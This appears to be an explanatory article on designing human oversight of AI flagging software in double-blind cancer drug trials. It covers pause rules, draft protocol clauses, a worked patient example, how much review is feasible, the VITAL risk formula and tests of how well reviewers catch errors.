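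Comparing the share of flags that reviewers reject in each arm can suggest a bias that isn't there. A reviewer who made no mistakes would reject 73% of the dose flags in the treated arm and 97% in the placebo arm, because people on placebo rarely need a lower dose and nearly all of their flags are false. The committee should instead compare how often the AI flags visits at which the dose should stay the same, which is 5% in each arm.

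A real difference in the AI's sensitivity between arms can be hard to detect. If its sensitivity for progression fell from 0.90 to 0.80 in the treated arm, a sample of 100 unflagged participants there would contain about eight missed progressions instead of four, a gap that chance alone could easily produce. The committee should know how large a bias its samples could miss. Otherwise, it may take a finding of no difference as proof that there is no bias.

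### Pausing, updating and analysing

Before the trial starts, the sponsor should decide what would make it pause the AI. Suppose reviewers check 100 participants whose disease is stable, and the sponsor pauses the AI if it has wrongly flagged 10 or more. If the AI's error rate is 5%, as expected, the chance of a pause is about 3%. That chance rises to about 55% if the error rate is 10%, and to about 95% if it is 15%. A lower limit would catch problems sooner but pause a sound AI more often. Repeating the check also makes a pause more likely, whether or not the AI is sound.

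The protocol must also say how the trial works while the AI is paused. People have to take over its readings, so the sponsor needs to keep enough readers available. Investigators can be told that the AI is off, but not that its errors were concentrated in one arm, because that could help them guess who is taking the drug.

Updates to the AI should wait until the trial is over unless the current version is unsafe. If the sponsor has to change the model, the protocol should require approval of the amendment, a new accuracy check in both arms and a re-reading of all earlier scans. Contracts should also cover updates, because a company that supplies the AI over the internet could change it without telling anyone running the trial.

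The statisticians should analyse the endpoint with and without the AI's readings, and the protocol should state in advance which result is the main one. If people read only the scans that the AI flagged, the second analysis still depends on the AI, because any progression it missed remains undetected. A random sample of scans from both arms, read in full by people, gives a fairer comparison.

SPIRIT 2025 also includes an item on what outcome data to collect from participants who stop treatment. If they stop after an AI flags progression, the protocol should require continued scans on the original schedule, because without them it may be impossible to show that the flag was wrong.

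### Draft clauses for two kinds of flag

Suppose a double-blind trial has visits every three weeks and scans every eight weeks. One AI reads blood results and symptom questionnaires and flags possible dose reductions. Another measures tumours and flags possible progression. The protocol could contain clauses like these, although the time limits are judgements and another trial might set different ones.

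| Clause | Flag for a dose reduction | Flag for possible progression |
|---|---|---|
| Role | The software may propose a lower dose. Only a physician may change the dose. | The software decides only whether a second radiologist reads the scan. Its measurements never count towards the endpoint. |
| Reviewer | The investigator who saw the participant that day, or a named deputy | A radiologist outside the hospital who does not know the treatment, the dose history or the AI's reading |
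| First judgement | The investigator enters side-effect grades and a planned dose before the software shows its result. | The radiologist locks the measurements before the software compares them with its own. |
| Missing data | The software shows "unable to assess" and the investigator decides without it. | A second radiologist reads the scan. |
| Deadline | Before the pharmacy releases the next dose | Five working days for all readings |
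| No response | The pharmacy holds the dose. After 24 hours the trial's on-call physician decides. | Treatment continues unless the investigator has a medical reason to stop it. The coordinator sends the scan to another radiologist. |
| Disagreement | The investigator's decision stands. An independent physician reviews every rejected flag for a severe side effect within one day. | If the two radiologists disagree, a third chooses between their readings. |
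| Unflagged cases | An independent physician reviews borderline visits and a random sample. | A second radiologist reads a random 10% of scans on which the first radiologist and the AI agree. |

The last clause in the right-hand column also protects blinding. If second readers got only disputed scans, they would know that the AI and a colleague had disagreed. Mixing in undisputed scans makes that harder to guess.

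For example, a woman with lung cancer writes in her questionnaire, the evening before her fourth visit, that she is tired and that her daughter has been helping her get dressed. At the visit, she tells her oncologist that she no longer has the energy to shop. The oncologist records grade 2 fatigue and plans to pause the drug until the fatigue eases, then restart it at the same dose.

The software then shows its flag for possible grade 3 fatigue and a lower dose. The screen also shows the sentence about her daughter, the software's version, and a note that the blood results are complete. The pharmacy system holds her tablets. The oncologist asks about the sentence, and the patient says she is too tired to dress herself most mornings, which makes the fatigue grade 3. The oncologist changes the grade, writes down what the patient said, and signs an order to restart one dose level lower once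 the fatigue has eased.

The daughter might instead have been helping because of a sprained shoulder. The oncologist would then reject the flag, note that reason and keep the original plan, and an independent physician would review the decision within a day. In both cases the record contains the oncologist's first grade, the AI's flag, the final grade and the reason. The statistician can later check whether the flag was right and whether it changed anything.

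The smallest sum of her tumour diameters so far is 63 mm, so progression begins at 75.6 mm. On her next scan, the first radiologist measures 72 mm, which is stable, and the AI measures 77 mm, which would be progression. A second radiologist, who knows neither result, measures 73 mm. Both radiologists find her stable, so she stays on the drug and the trial records no endpoint. Her oncologist never sees the AI's measurement, but the statistician counts it as a probable false flag in her trial arm.

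The dose flag goes to the treating oncologist because the patient's care may have to change that day. The trial withholds the progression flag from the oncologist because it could lead them to stop a treatment that works and could bias their later judgements.

### Reviewing everything or only some of it

People who run trials disagree about how much of an AI's output humans have to review. In the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative's summary *Emerging Programs AI Workgroup Meeting #5* (2025), participants called human review "non-negotiable" however good the AI becomes. Experts who met at Duke Clinical Research Institute six months later also wanted human oversight, but thought reviewing every output was not feasible at scale.

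The two groups discussed different work. The CTTI meeting was about AI that helps set up a trial's data system, and its main example had no access to patient data. In that setting, staff can check each piece of the AI's work once, before the system goes live. The Duke meeting covered late-stage trials, including data from wearable sensors that produce more readings than people could check.

Whether people can review every output depends on what counts as an output, as the invented trial shows. If all 800 participants stay for a year, they make about 13,600 visits and the software raises roughly 810 dose flags. Reviewing the flags at five minutes each is easy, because it takes about 68 hours spread across all the hospitals. Reviewing every visit at the same rate would be expensive, taking more than 1,100 hours. If each participant also wore a sensor that took one reading a minute, the trial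 would collect about 420 million readings, which would be impossible to review in full.

*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) proposes that the amount of oversight depend on risk. A researcher would approve, change or reject an AI's predictions of safety problems in a trial. The AI would process most reports of non-serious side effects alone and pass the difficult ones to people.

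Giving reports of non-serious side effects less human review saves effort where mistakes do little harm, but it depends on sorting the cases correctly. If the AI does the sorting and wrongly labels a serious side effect non-serious, that report gets the least checking. It would be safer to have the investigator grade the side effect first, or to have people review a sample of the reports that the AI called non-serious.

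The Duke group also suggested supervisory AI agents that watch the main model and alert people when its quality drops. These agents might help with sensor data, but the experts noted that they could make the system more complex and fragile, and that they need research themselves. A supervisor built on a similar model could also make the same mistakes.

In most drug trials, people should review every flag that could change a participant's treatment, because these flags are few enough to review in full and one mistake can do serious harm. For visits and scans with no flag, checking a sample is reasonable. Triage by confidence makes more sense for events that an AI adjudicates after treatment has ended. It has worked fairly well in finished trials, and a late correction can still fix the result.

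### Testing the reviewers as well as the AI

Even full review protects participants only if the reviewers catch mistakes. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, November 2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, argues that companies should test human review as part of the system instead of assuming that it works. Agents plan and carry out tasks in several steps, but the argument applies just as well to simpler software that raises flags.

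Burugupalli and colleagues rate a system's risk before counting human review as a safeguard. They start with a score from 1 to 10 for how independently the AI acts, then multiply it by factors for how hard its actions are to reverse, how hard they are to understand, and how much they could affect patients:

Risk = autonomy × reversibility × transparency × patient impact

Under VITAL, an AI that only makes recommendations scores 5 for autonomy. Reasonable ratings for the dose software would be 3 for direct effects on care, 1.25 for transparency, and 1.5 for reversibility, because nobody can take back a dose. These scores multiply to about 28, which is classed as very high risk. Having a physician involved doesn't lower that starting score, and the company has to show what difference the physician makes.

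The same formula is less suitable for endpoints. An AI that reads scans after treatment has ended might score 5 × 1 × 1.25 × 1.25, or about 8, which is moderate, yet the Duke experts put AI that determines endpoints in their highest tier. For other settings, Burugupalli and colleagues suggest replacing the patient factor with one for other kinds of harm, such as errors in financial reports. Replacing it with a rating of 3 for harm to the trial's evidence would raise the score to about 19, which is high.

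By one account, a reviewer is effective only with enough information, authority and time to prevent harm. A physician who sees only "reduce dose" can reject an absurd recommendation, but can't see that the software used last month's blood test. The timing of the review also matters, since a physician who approved the software's settings before the trial began has little control over the flags it raises later.

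VITAL is still untested as a method. Burugupalli and colleagues applied it to four planning and operational tasks, such as choosing trial sites. None involved dose or endpoint flags. They describe the numbers in the formula as illustrative, and under one alternative set of values three of the four tasks fell into a lower risk category. An evaluation at AstraZeneca and the research company IQVIA should take 12 to 18 months. It may measure whether independent assessors give the same system the same rating, and how many known kinds of failure the tests detect.

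A drug trial's sponsor could test reviewers before enrolment, without waiting for those results, by giving them realistic cases in a separate training system, some with wrong flags and some with missing flags. If they caught 36 of 40 errors, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate would be about 76% to 97%, so a sponsor who needed to be confident of at least 90% would have to use more cases. The errors should include believable ones, such as a dose one level too low. Physicians at Imperial College caught most extreme doses, but those are the easiest to notice.

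The sponsor should repeat the test during the trial. Gaube and colleagues point out that people struggle to stay alert during long periods of passive monitoring. A reviewer who passed in the first week may have seen hundreds of false flags by the end of the year. The test cases should stay out of real patients' records, where a planted error could change a patient's dose.
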